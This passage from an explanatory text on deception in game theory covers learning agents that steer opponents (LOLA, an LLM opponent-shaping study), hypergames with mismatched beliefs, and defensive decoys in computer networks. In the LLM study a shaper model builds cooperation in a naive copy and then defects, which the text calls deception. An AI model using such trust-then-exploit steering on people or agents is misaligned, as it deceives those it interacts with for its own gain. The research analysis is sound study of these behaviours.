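where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The first term is the naive step. In the second, $\nabla_1\nabla_2 V_2$ measures how a change in agent 1's strategy would redirect agent 2's next learning step, and $\nabla_2 V_1$ measures how much agent 1 stands to gain from changes in agent 2's strategy. The agent is therefore willing to give up some payoff now if this makes its opponent learn something useful to it.

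Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The average payoffs per round, with later rounds counting slightly less, were as follows.

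| | Other agent: naive | Other agent: LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 |

Two naive learners end up defecting almost all the time. When one agent steers, it does better than the other, but both do better than under mutual defection. When both steer, they nearly always cooperate. In a separate set of 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents learned to play *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first and then copying the other's last move) 81% of the time. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who hadn't programmed the strategy in.

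An agent choosing between the two rules would do better with LOLA whichever rule the other agent used, so two LOLA agents are in equilibrium when these are the only options. Foerster and colleagues also tried a second-order version, which models its opponent as a LOLA agent. It earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earns against itself, so the extra level of modelling gained nothing. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because they compared only three learning rules, all of which improve by small steps, and left open whether an opponent that searches more widely could exploit LOLA.

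Mutual steering has a different effect in matching pennies, where the agents can't gain by cooperating. Naive learners drifted into nearly predictable strategies and never settled at the Nash equilibrium, while LOLA agents reached it in 98.8% of runs. Foerster and colleagues suggest that each LOLA agent predicts that exploiting its opponent now would leave the agent itself easier to exploit after the opponent's next learning step.

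LOLA requires a model of how its opponent learns, and in these experiments it also had direct access to the opponent's strategy. When the agents had to infer each other's strategies from behaviour in a more complex coin-collecting game, they cooperated less reliably. LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. M-FOS, a successor from 2022, removes both limits. It treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game and learns by trial and error how to influence that learning.

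*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to a small language model. One copy, the shaper, played five consecutive 20-round games against another copy, a naive learner. The naive learner updated after every game, while the shaper updated only after all five and could see a running count of past outcomes. The shaper could therefore learn how its play affected the other's learning over several updates.

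| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In chicken, each player can swerve or go straight, and the one who goes straight wins unless both do. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but each can safely catch a hare alone. Shaping severely reduced the opponent's payoff in the first two games and tripled it in the last. The opponent is a naive learner in every pairing, so the results don't show what happens when two shaping agents meet. LOLA's record gives some reason to expect that the extreme exploitation wouldn't persist against another shaper.

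### When steering is deception

An agent can steer another's learning without misleading it. Tit-for-tat is the clearest case. Each agent rewards cooperation and punishes defection, the other learns to expect this, and the strategy would work at least as well if the agent announced it. The same is true of the stag hunt, and probably of chicken, where the shaper goes straight from early in training until its opponent learns to swerve. The opponent is not misled, because it correctly expects the shaper to go straight.

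In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it to almost nothing. Opponents that were less cooperative at first needed encouragement for longer. By the end, the opponent was cooperating with an agent that almost always defected, and it earned 0.10 a round when it could have earned about 1 by defecting too. It had learned to cooperate earlier, when cooperation was still rewarded. If the shaper had published its plan, an opponent that understood it would have defected, so this is deception by the same test that separates the Hider's alternating coins from a fair coin toss.

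That conclusion depends on treating the opponent's learned habits as an expectation. Unlike a player who uses fictitious play, a naive learner of this kind doesn't tally past actions or make explicit forecasts. But its updates improve its payoff only if the other agent keeps behaving as it has, and the shaper benefits by making that assumption false.

Payoffs alone can't show whether one agent has deceived another. When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, the unequal payoffs of −1.28 and −1.54 could come from an open, firm policy of rewards and punishments, or from a pattern that the naive learner misreads. A false belief isn't enough to show deception either. When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner, but neither has done anything to cause that mistake, and both earn more than they would as naive learners.

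## How can a model describe players who believe they are in different games?

Game theorists usually assume that all the players know which game they are in and know that the others know it too. The two firms that deceived each other break this assumption. In 1977, Bennett proposed a model for such situations, called a *hypergame*. It gives each player a separate *perceptual game*, which is the situation as that player believes it to be. As Kovach, Gibson and Lamont explain in *Hypergame Theory* (2015), a player may misjudge what the others want, overlook some of their actions, or not know that somebody else is taking part.

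### Rock, paper and perhaps scissors

*A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates the idea with rock-paper-scissors. One player, called the Novice here, doesn't know that scissors exists. The other, the Expert, knows all three actions. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

In the Novice's game, paper beats rock and ties with itself, so it is always the better choice. The Novice therefore plays paper and expects the Expert to do the same. (In the survey's formal version the Novice prefers ties to any other result, which doesn't fit a game where paper beats rock.)

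The Expert's choice depends on what it knows about the Novice's mistake. Hypergame theorists distinguish several levels:

| Level | Who knows what | Expert plays | Novice plays | Expert's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth | Both know about scissors, and both know this | each action a third of the time | each action a third of the time | 0 |
| First | The Novice doesn't know about scissors, and the Expert is unaware of this | each action a third of the time | paper | 0 |
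| Second | The Expert knows that the Novice doesn't know about scissors | scissors | paper | 1 |
| Third | The Novice has found out about scissors, and knows that the Expert hasn't noticed | scissors | rock | −1 |

At the first level, the Novice's ignorance does not lower its average payoff. But a third of the time it loses to an action that wasn't in its game, which Bennett called a *strategic surprise*. Trencsenyi and colleagues compare the example to Bennett and Dando's 1979 analysis of the fall of France.

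The second-level Expert is a deceiver only if it has avoided scissors in earlier rounds to keep the Novice ignorant. At the third level, the deceiver is a Novice that keeps playing paper for a while to seem ignorant.

Formally, a first-level hypergame for two players is a pair of games, and a second-level hypergame is a pair of first-level ones:

$$H^1 = \{G_1,\, G_2\}, \qquad H^2 = \big\{\{G_{11}, G_{12}\},\, \{G_{21}, G_{22}\}\big\}$$

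Here $G_{12}$ is the game that player 1 believes player 2 is playing. A third level adds games such as $G_{212}$, the game that player 2 believes player 1 believes player 2 is playing. The levels can continue forever, but Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at three because experiments suggest that people seldom reason further.

### Several kinds of equilibrium

At a Nash equilibrium, each player best-responds to the others in a game they all share. Without a shared game, theorists have to choose which parts of this definition to keep. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) gives an example in which much depends on this choice. Two players can each give way or stand firm. Player 1 thinks they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and Player 2 thinks they are in a game of chicken. Player 1's payoff comes first.

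| | Player 1's game | Player 2's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only Player 1 gives way | 1, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Only Player 2 gives way | 4, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Both stand firm | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In a *hyper Nash equilibrium*, each player chooses an action that belongs to some Nash equilibrium of its own perceptual game. Player 1 has to stand firm. Player 2 can stand firm or give way, because its game has one equilibrium in which it gives way and another in which Player 1 does. So there are two hyper Nash equilibria, and in one of them both players stand firm because each expects the other to give way.

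A *best response equilibrium* requires each action to be the best reply, in the player's own game, to what the other player actually does. The only such outcome here is for Player 1 to stand firm and Player 2 to give way. If both players are right about their own payoffs, this is the Nash equilibrium of the real game. The outcome still surprises Player 1, who thinks Player 2 accepted a payoff of 1 when it could have had 2. In Player 2's own game, giving way earns 2 instead of 1. For Kovach and colleagues, a main use of hypergames is to explain how a sensible decision can look irrational to an opponent.

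The strictest concept is a *stable hyper Nash equilibrium*, an outcome that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's perceptual game. This example has none. When players reach one, they see what they expected and have no reason to revise their beliefs. In another of Sasaki and Kijima's examples, each player has an action that the other doesn't know about, but both perceptual games share an equilibrium in which neither player uses that action. They could play this equilibrium indefinitely without discovering each other's unknown action. Sasaki and Kijima's *Preservation of Misperceptions* studies how such mistaken beliefs survive repeated play.

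Trencsenyi and colleagues call the strictest version *hypergame Nash equilibrium*. By that definition, the Expert who beats the Novice with scissors is not in equilibrium, because the Novice's game does not contain that outcome. The concept therefore suits deceptions that the target never notices and excludes strategic surprise.

For hypergames with nested beliefs, theorists often start from the innermost game, find its Nash equilibrium and work outwards by best responses. *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (Sasaki, 2014) shows how this method can fail. Player 1 sees the following game.

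| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 believes that Player 2 makes only one mistake, which is to think that against x, Player 1 would get 3 from a and 2 from b. In the game that Player 1 attributes to Player 2, the only equilibrium without randomising is for Player 1 to play c and Player 2 to play z. By the usual method, Player 1 therefore expects z and plays c, hoping to earn 1. But Player 2 could also reasonably play x or y, since each is a best response to something that Player 1 might reasonably do, and Player 1 would earn 3 by playing b against either.

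In Sasaki's example, Player 2 doesn't know that c and z exist, and in its own game y is always better than x. Player 1 therefore gets nothing from c and would have got 3 from b. Sasaki proposes predicting every action that a chain of reasonable beliefs can support. Here that leaves both b and c, so the prediction is safer but less precise. The problem arises partly from leaving out mixed strategies. With them, the game Player 1 thinks Player 2 is playing has a second equilibrium, in which Player 2 plays x and y equally often, and Player 1's best response to that is b.

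### Guesses about the opponent

The Expert in the second-level game was certain of what the Novice believed. A player who isn't certain can use the *hypergame normal form*, which Vane developed around 2000 for military planning. It is a payoff table with extra rows for different guesses about how the opponent will play, each with a probability. Trencsenyi and colleagues fill one in for rock-paper-scissors.

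| Guess about the opponent | Weight | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't play scissors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| It plays like people in online games | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| It plays the Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.415** | **0.420** | **0.165** |

Against the weighted average, paper wins 41.5% of the time and loses 16.5% of the time, so it earns about 0.25. Scissors earns almost nothing, and rock loses about 0.25.

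A player who relies on these guesses may be badly wrong, especially if the opponent has anticipated them. Vane therefore added a number $g$ between 0 and 1, the "fear of being outguessed", which shifts weight from the expected payoff to the worst case:

$$\text{HEU} = (1-g)\times \text{expected payoff} + g \times \text{worst-case payoff}$$

The worst case for paper is −1, so its *hypergame expected utility* (HEU) is about $0.25(1-g) - g$, which reaches zero when $g$ is about 0.2. The equilibrium strategy averages zero against any opponent, so a player whose fear $g$ is above about 0.2 should ignore its guesses and randomise. Another of Vane's plans is to play the equilibrium of one of the restricted games. If the opponent has only rock and paper, that means playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third.

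| Plan | HEU with no fear | HEU if $g$ is 0.1 | HEU if $g$ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Paper two thirds, scissors one third | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advice depends heavily on how the player fills in the table. In the current table, the opponent who can't play scissors chooses rock and paper equally often, but the Novice, who doesn't know about scissors, would always choose paper. With that change to the first row, scissors earns about 0.5 and paper earns nothing. The formula doesn't determine the table's entries or the value of $g$. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a general way to fill in and update the table during play.

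### What a surprised player learns

The Expert can surprise the Novice with scissors only once. After that, the Novice knows the full game and the Expert can expect no more than zero. If every round is worth one point, the Expert gains only one point from the secret however long the game lasts, whereas the Hider who alternated against fictitious play could win every round. But the Expert loses nothing by waiting to use scissors, because it can tie every round with paper. If the stakes vary, it should save scissors for the most valuable round. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception (Technical Report)* (2021) models such changes in what a player knows with a graph that tracks the target's perceptual game as play reveals more of the deceiver's actions.

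A surprise may also change what a player believes about its opponent's preferences. In *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, Gharesifard and Cortés model this with a rule called *swap learning*. The players take turns, and each ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. The target also has a belief about the deceiver's ranking. If the deceiver moves from one outcome to another that the target believed was lower in that ranking, the target concludes that it was mistaken and swaps the two.

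A small market has an established firm, which can charge a high or a low price, and a newcomer, which can enter or stay out. At first, the newcomer correctly believes that the established firm would rather tolerate a competitor than fight a price war. The established firm then starts a price war anyway.

| Rank | Newcomer's own preferences | What it first thinks the established firm prefers | What it thinks after the price war |
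|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in, high price | out, high price | out, high price |
| 2 | out, high price | out, low price | out, low price |
| 3 | out, low price | in, high price | in, low price |
| 4 | in, low price | in, low price | in, high price |

The newcomer leaves, and the established firm raises its price again. The newcomer would still like to be in the market at the high price, but it now expects the established firm to answer any new entry with a low price, and it would rather stay out than compete at that price. In Gharesifard and Cortés's terms, the established firm has removed one of the newcomer's moves.

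Swap learning always brings the learner closer to the truth if the other player acts rationally by the standards of the model. The established firm deliberately violates this condition by accepting an outcome it dislikes. The newcomer never considers that a move might be a pretence, so it goes from a true belief to a false one. A real newcomer might well suspect a bluff and want to see more than one price war before changing its mind.

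Gharesifard and Cortés also ask how long a deceiver can avoid contradicting the target's beliefs. They call a sequence of moves *stealthy* if only the last one does so. Suppose the deceiver wants to stop the target from moving from outcome $x$ to outcome $y$. A stealthy sequence can achieve this exactly when two conditions hold:

1. If the target made the move, the deceiver would have some reply that left the target worse off than at $x$.
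2. By moves that the target would expect, play can reach an outcome in which the target has taken the same action as in $y$, and which the target thinks the deceiver likes at least as much as $y$.

From there, the deceiver makes the harmful move, and the target learns the wrong lesson. In the market example, the newcomer stays out while the price is high in $x$, and is in the market while the price is high in $y$. The second condition holds as soon as the newcomer enters, so the established firm can start the price war immediately.

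Stealth makes planning easier for the deceiver. Every surprise changes the target's beliefs and therefore its later behaviour, so a plan with many surprises quickly becomes hard to compute. A stealthy deceiver can use the same model of the target until the end. It still needs the final surprise, which creates the false belief.

### Hypergames and Bayesian games

When Bennett proposed hypergames, economists already had a model for players with different information, the *Bayesian game*, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. In a Bayesian game, each player has one of several types, which determines the player's payoffs and the probabilities they assign to the other players' types. The signalling games and the security games with uncertain attackers are Bayesian games, so it is reasonable to ask whether hypergames add anything.

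Sasaki and Kijima prove that a Bayesian game can represent any first-level hypergame. When someone is unaware of a player, they add that player to the person's perceptual game with a single action, "not taking part". When someone is unaware of an action, they add it to the person's perceptual game with a payoff of minus infinity for whoever uses it. The perceptual games then differ only in their payoffs, and each becomes a type. In the first-level game of rock-paper-scissors, each player has one type that believes in the full game and another that believes playing scissors gives a payoff of minus infinity. Each type is certain that the other player shares its view.

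When a hypergame is converted into a Bayesian game, its hyper Nash equilibria correspond exactly to the Bayesian game's equilibria, considering only the actions of the players' actual types. Every best response equilibrium also has a counterpart, though the Bayesian game may have additional equilibria. Not every Bayesian game can be converted into a hypergame, so by this measure Bayesian games are the more general model.

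However, the result is an unusual Bayesian game, because in most applications the players' beliefs all follow from one set of probabilities that everybody knows. That is why the attacker who faced hidden decoys was right about how many there were. The Novice gives the truth a probability of zero, a belief that no shared set of probabilities can produce. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's view that false beliefs can't occur in a traditional equilibrium therefore doesn't apply to hypergames.

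Sasaki and Kijima defend hypergames partly because they are more convenient than Bayesian games. A Bayesian game requires an action for every type of every player, including types that nobody has. In one of their examples, the hypergame has two best response equilibria, while its Bayesian version has 48 equilibria. These 48 produce only three outcomes, since most of them differ only in what the imaginary types would do. The third outcome is an artefact of the conversion, in which each player uses an action that the other was unaware of in the hypergame. Existing Bayesian concepts also have no counterpart to the stable hyper Nash equilibrium.

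A stronger argument concerns *unawareness*. The Novice has never thought of scissors, whereas a player who thinks scissors is disastrous has considered it and ruled it out. This difference doesn't matter in a single round, because both kinds of player leave scissors out of their plans. But once the Expert plays scissors and wins, the Novice may see immediately that it is a good action. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how the Novice should update, because the Novice had given the event a probability of zero. *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games* (2024) draws a similar distinction between players who know that they don't know something and players who are unaware that they don't know it.

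Hypergames solve only part of this problem. Sasaki and Kijima concede that a hypergame with a missing action doesn't show whether the player rejected the action or never thought of it. A hypergame also doesn't determine what the player will believe after a surprise. Gharesifard and Cortés had to add swap learning for this, and their version covers mistakes about preferences but not unknown actions. For a single round, a hypergame is therefore mainly a simpler way to write down an unusual Bayesian game. It is more useful when play continues after a surprise, if the modeller has a believable rule for how the players revise their games.

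### How researchers use hypergames

Bennett and Vane developed their models mainly to analyse conflicts, usually after the event. Researchers also made early attempts to use hypergames while decisions were still open, including one by Bennett and two colleagues during a shipping industry crisis. To find out how far researchers have moved beyond analysis, Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" and got 380 results by April 2026.

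| | Papers |
|---|---|
| Search results | 380 |
| Duplicates | −29 |
| Not in English | −18 |
| Surveys and reviews | −8 |
| No real use of hypergames | −202 |
| Hypergames only as a tool for an outside analyst | −74 |
| **Hypergames that inform an agent's own decisions** | **49** |

Almost half of the 49 papers are purely theoretical, and only 15 test a working system in realistic conditions. Nine of those 15 use simplified versions of the hierarchy of beliefs, which suggests that the full hierarchy is hard to put into practice. Vane's table appears in at most 13 papers, all about computer security, the largest field of application. The research community is small, and one group of collaborators wrote 11 of the papers.

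Trencsenyi and colleagues also criticise the lack of a standard language in which an agent could represent a hypergame and update it during play. Existing software handles only fixed or very simple cases. Few papers connect the beliefs in a hypergame to an account of how agents form them, and only three of the 49 papers explicitly describe the agent's internal design.

*Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) looks for perceptual games that would make a given outcome rational. Without restrictions, such games always exist, because one can give every player a game in which whatever it did was the best choice. A hypergame that fits a past event is therefore weak evidence about what the players believed. To test the explanation, a historian would need letters, orders or other records from before the event, and an experimenter would need to ask the players what they expected or control what they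 were told.

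## How are decoys in computer networks modelled, and do they work?

People who break into a computer network usually begin by mapping it to find out which machines it has and what software they run. A defender can make that map wrong by adding decoys, such as virtual machines that answer a scan the way real servers would, or false documents and passwords that no legitimate user has reason to touch. The defender can also make real machines misreport their software, or hide some of the connections between them. Zhu, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*, distinguish two goals of such deception, protecting the valuable machines and detecting the attack. A decoy serves both goals because it takes up time the attacker could have used on real machines, and because anyone who touches it is probably an intruder.

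The defender is therefore the deceiver here and the attacker is the target, unlike in the security games where attackers falsified the defender's data.

### Two views of one network

Ferguson-Walter, Fugate and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theory for Adaptive Defensive Cyber Deception*, model the situation as a hypergame made up of three games:

$$(G,\; G^A,\; G^D)$$

The true game is $G$, and $G^A$ and $G^D$ are the games the attacker and the defender believe they are in. In the paper's example, the defender knows everything, so $G^D$ is the same as $G$.

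The example starts when an attacker scans a decoy that looks like a database server. The defender can respond in five ways, but the attacker knows about only three of them.

| Defender's response | Does the attacker know it is possible? | What the attacker notices |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | yes | nothing |
| block the attacker's address | yes | the block |
| slow down new connections | yes | the delay |
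| disable logins on the decoy | no | nothing |
| start another decoy | no | nothing |

The defender disables logins. The attacker notices nothing, concludes that nobody saw the scan, and tries to log in. This is worth 10 in the game it believes it is playing, but in the true game the login fails and the attacker gets −20, because it has wasted effort and shown the defender which stolen password it holds.

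Suppose the network also has a real file server that is worth 5 to the attacker.

| Attacker's choice | Payoff in the attacker's game | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| log in to the "database server" | 10 | −20 |
| log in to the file server | 5 | 5 |
| leave | 0 | 0 |

The attacker chooses the database server, but with correct information it would have chosen the file server. The deception lowers its payoff by 25. The defender's planning problem is easy, because it only has to find the attacker's best choice in $G^A$ and make that choice a bad one in $G$.

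The attacker is easy to deceive because it has no suspicions. If it believed there was more than a 1/6 chance that the database server was a decoy, it would switch to the file server. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues assume a naive attacker for simplicity and leave modelling how the attacker learns, for instance from a failed login, to future work.

### Steering an attacker towards a decoy

Most intrusions take more than two moves. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2020) models an intrusion as a graph of possible situations. Each situation specifies where the attacker is, how the defender has set up the network and whose turn it is. Labels mark the situations that matter, such as "the attacker has reached the critical server" or "the attacker is on a decoy". Both players have the same graph, except that the attacker's copy lacks the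 decoy labels.

One example has four machines, numbered 0 to 3. The attacker starts at machine 0, moves to machine 1 and wants to reach machine 3. After each move by the attacker, the defender can switch the network between two layouts. From machine 1, the attacker can continue to 2 or 3 in layout A, but only to 2 in layout B. Machine 2 leads to 3 in both layouts.

If all four machines are real, the attacker always gets to machine 3. Now let machine 2 be a decoy.

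| Situation | Attacker knows about the decoy | Attacker doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| at machine 1, defender's turn | defender switches to B, and the attacker has no safe way forward | defender switches to B, and the attacker walks into the decoy |
| at machine 1 in layout A, attacker's turn | attacker goes to 3 and wins | attacker may go to 2 or 3 |

In the bottom right cell, both moves look equally good to the attacker, because it thinks machine 2 leads to machine 3 as well. The defender may win from there, while from the cell above it is certain to win.

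For larger networks, a computer can find the situations in which the defender is certain to win:

1. Solve the game with the attacker's labels, to find every situation from which the attacker believes it can force a win.
2. Go to the true game and delete each attacker move that leaves this set, since an attacker who thinks it is winning wouldn't make such a move. In situations where the attacker believes that the defender is winning, also delete any defender move that would look like a blunder, since it would tell the attacker that something was wrong.
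3. Solve what remains of the true game for a defender strategy that wins against every move the attacker still has.

The last step works backwards from the situations in which the defender has already won. It adds any situation where the defender has a move into this group or where all of the attacker's remaining moves lead into it, and repeats until there is nothing to add. The resulting strategy succeeds with probability one because it works whichever promising-looking move the attacker picks. It is also stealthy, meaning that the attacker never sees the defender do anything inconsistent with the attacker's version of the game.

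Kulkarni and Fu tried the method on a simulated network of six machines, one of them a decoy. The attacker had to take over two particular machines without touching the decoy. The defender could only suspend two non-critical services, both on the same machine. The defender could guarantee a win from 131 situations if the attacker knew about the decoy, and from 193 if the attacker didn't. In the starting situation, the defender correctly believed it was winning, and the attacker mistakenly believed the same of itself.

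These numbers count situations without measuring how often each would occur. The guarantee also depends entirely on the second step, so it doesn't cover an attacker who makes a move that looks bad in its own game, whether out of suspicion or by accident.

### Intruders who stay

Some intruders spend months in a network, working through several stages from looking around to stealing data. *Foureye* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2021) simulates such attacks as a repeated hypergame on a network of 500 machines with 75 honeypots. When an intruder leaves with the data or the defender evicts it, a new one arrives. The simulation ends when the network fails, either because intruders control too many of the important machines or because too few machines are still in service.

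Each side has eight actions. Four of the defender's are deceptive: switching on the honeypots, spreading false information about weaknesses, planting fake keys and hiding connections. The players use Vane's hypergame expected utility, but here the fear of being outguessed, $g$, follows from a formula. For the attacker it is

$$g = 1 - e^{-0.8\,d/t}$$

where $t$ is the time the attacker has spent watching the network. The number $d$ is 1 if the defender doesn't deceive, and is higher if the deception is expensive or the attacker is bad at spotting it. An attacker who spots half of all deceptions has a $d$ of 2 against one of medium cost.

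| Time spent watching | Attacker's uncertainty without deception | With deception ($d = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The formula assumes that deception makes attackers more uncertain, so the simulation can show what follows from that assumption but can't be evidence for it.

Wan and colleagues compared four versions, with and without deception, and with and without perfect information about the opponent's action. The networks lasted about 80 rounds without deception and much longer with it. They lasted longest when there was deception and each player was unsure what the other was doing.

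Although this version kept the system running longest, it gave the defender the lowest expected utility of the four. Losing one of the 500 machines lowers the defender's utility by at most 0.04, while switching on the honeypots lowers it by 3. The defender therefore chooses its actions using a number that mostly measures the penalties for its own defensive actions. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that high utility needn't go with a long system lifetime, but the mismatch makes it hard to treat the simulation as a test of good strategy.

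Some of the extra lifetime doesn't come from false beliefs either. In the versions with deception, the defender lets low-risk intruders stay to study them, and it rechecks alarms before evicting anyone. This improves its detection system, and it removes fewer healthy machines by mistake. A fairer comparison would have let the defender without deception recheck alarms too.

### Attackers who expect to be deceived

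An attacker who has read about honeypots won't assume a scan is accurate. *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) models a defender that only changes how its real machines look in a scan and adds no decoys. It compares a naive attacker with an informed one, who knows exactly how the defender chooses these disguises. The attacker can't distinguish machines that look the same, so its expected gain from attacking one of them at random is their average value.

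In one example, three machines are worth 10, 6 and 0 to the attacker. The first can only look like a Linux machine and the second only like a Windows machine. The third can look like either.

| Worthless machine looks like | Average worth of "Linux" | Average worth of "Windows" | Informed attacker gets | Naive attacker who prefers Windows gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Windows | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

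Against an informed attacker, the defender should make the worthless machine look like Linux. The attacker then gets 6, instead of the 10 it would get if it could tell the machines apart. Like the attacker who knew the share of decoys in a network, it knows the correct odds but can't identify the machine it wants. No disguise could reduce an informed attacker's payoff below 5.33, the average worth of all three machines, because at least one group of lookalikes must have an average worth at least that high.

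A defender who believes that the attacker is naive and likes Windows machines can do better with the other disguise, losing only 3 if it is right but 10 if it has misjudged the attacker. In simulations with random games, planning for a naive attacker also worked much better than the cautious plan when the attacker was naive, and clearly worse when the attacker was informed, except in the smallest networks.

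Finding the best disguises is NP-hard against an informed attacker, but against a naive one it is NP-hard only if disguises cost money and the defender has a limited budget. For the informed case, Schlenker and colleagues give a quick method that disguises one machine at a time, each time choosing the disguise that makes the attacker's best option worth as little as possible. The method repeats this for many random orderings of the machines and keeps the best result. With 15 machines, it took less than a second, and the attacker gained only about 2% to 3% more than under the optimal disguises. In a separate set of games, it found the optimum in 142 out of 150 games with 10 machines and 96 out of 150 with 20.

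The model is zero-sum, so the defender knows exactly what each machine is worth to the attacker. In *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information*, Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues (2019) call the model's assumptions unrealistic and replace it with one in which the two sides can value machines differently and the defender may be unsure of the attacker's values.

### Two kinds of caution

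There is also a case between the naive attacker and the informed one. An attacker may know that the defender lies, and roughly how much, without knowing what about. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, study this case. ("Honey-X" is a collective name for honeypots and similar lures.) The true payoffs form a table $G$. The defender shows the attacker a different table,

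$$G' = G + D$$

where the changes in each column of $D$, ignoring their signs, may add up to no more than a budget $\Delta$. The attacker knows the budget.

For example, suppose the two sites in the security game with one guard are servers A and B, worth 10 and 4 to the attacker. An attacker who knows these values attacks A two sevenths of the time and gains 2.86 on average, as before.

Now the defender makes server A appear to be worth 4 and server B 10, which takes a budget of 6. The attacker expects most of the protection to be at B, so it attacks A five sevenths of the time. The defender protects A in every round. The attacker gains only when it attacks B, which is really worth 4, so it averages about 1.14 per round.

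What should an attacker do if it wants to be safe against the worst lie that the budget allows? Gould and Vamvoudakis prove that it should behave exactly as if it believed the false table. If $x$ is the defender's strategy and $y$ is the attacker's, then

$$\min_{x,\,D}\; x^\top (G' - D)\, y \;=\; \min_{x}\; x^\top G'\, y \;-\; \Delta$$

Whatever the attacker does, the worst lie lowers its guaranteed payoff by the same amount, here 6. The ranking of its strategies doesn't change, so caution gives it no reason to pick a different one. (This is partly a result of how the budget works. If the attacker knew that the defender could lie only about server A, it would have a good reason to attack A less often.)

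For the defender, by contrast, caution removes any reason to deceive. A defender who wants the best guarantee against *any* behaviour by the attacker has to allow for the attacker happening to play the right strategy for the true game. Whichever false table it shows, it can then guarantee only what honest play would give it, a loss of 2.86 in the example.

To profit from the lie, the defender has to rely on a prediction of how the attacker will respond. If the attacker sees through the false values and realises that the defender always protects A, it can attack B every time and get 4, which is worse for the defender than honesty. In tests on 100 random games with five actions per player, where the attacker was assumed to respond as predicted, the defender's average gain grew with the size of the budget.

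### A test with professional attackers

In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues describe an experiment on how attackers respond to decoys. It involved more than 130 red teamers, professionals who attack networks at the owners' request to find their weaknesses. Each participant spent a day working alone on a copy of the same network, with instructions to collect as much useful information as possible without endangering later operations. The network had 50 real machines and, for about half of the participants, 50 decoys that answered scans convincingly but never let anyone in. Separately, about half of the participants read in their instructions that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was any.

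Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed the results for 123 of them.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, per person | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Alerts from one well-known attack on real machines, per person | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
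| Failure messages from that attack, whole group | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

The decoys hindered the participants. Those with decoys in their network sent about a quarter less data to the real machines than those without, and their typed commands mentioned an average of 23 real machines rather than 32. There was evidence that 6 participants with decoys stole files, compared with 13 without, but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

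Dilution explains part of this, because half of the machines in the network were decoys and an attacker choosing at random would have wasted half of their attacks on them. Decoys actually received 35% of the data packets and at least 52% of the commands that named a particular machine.

The warning didn't help the participants who faced decoys. Those who were warned set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who weren't. They also selected more decoys to attack with a common tool, 3.4 instead of 1.7. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think it more likely that the warned participants went looking for the deception than that the warning made decoys less effective at delaying people. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

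A separate analysis of the Tularosa data, *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, also found that decoys work better when attackers know about them, and that the effect seems to last. Shade, Rogers and colleagues ran a controlled test of deception on individual machines in *The Moonraker Study*. The deception prevented participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

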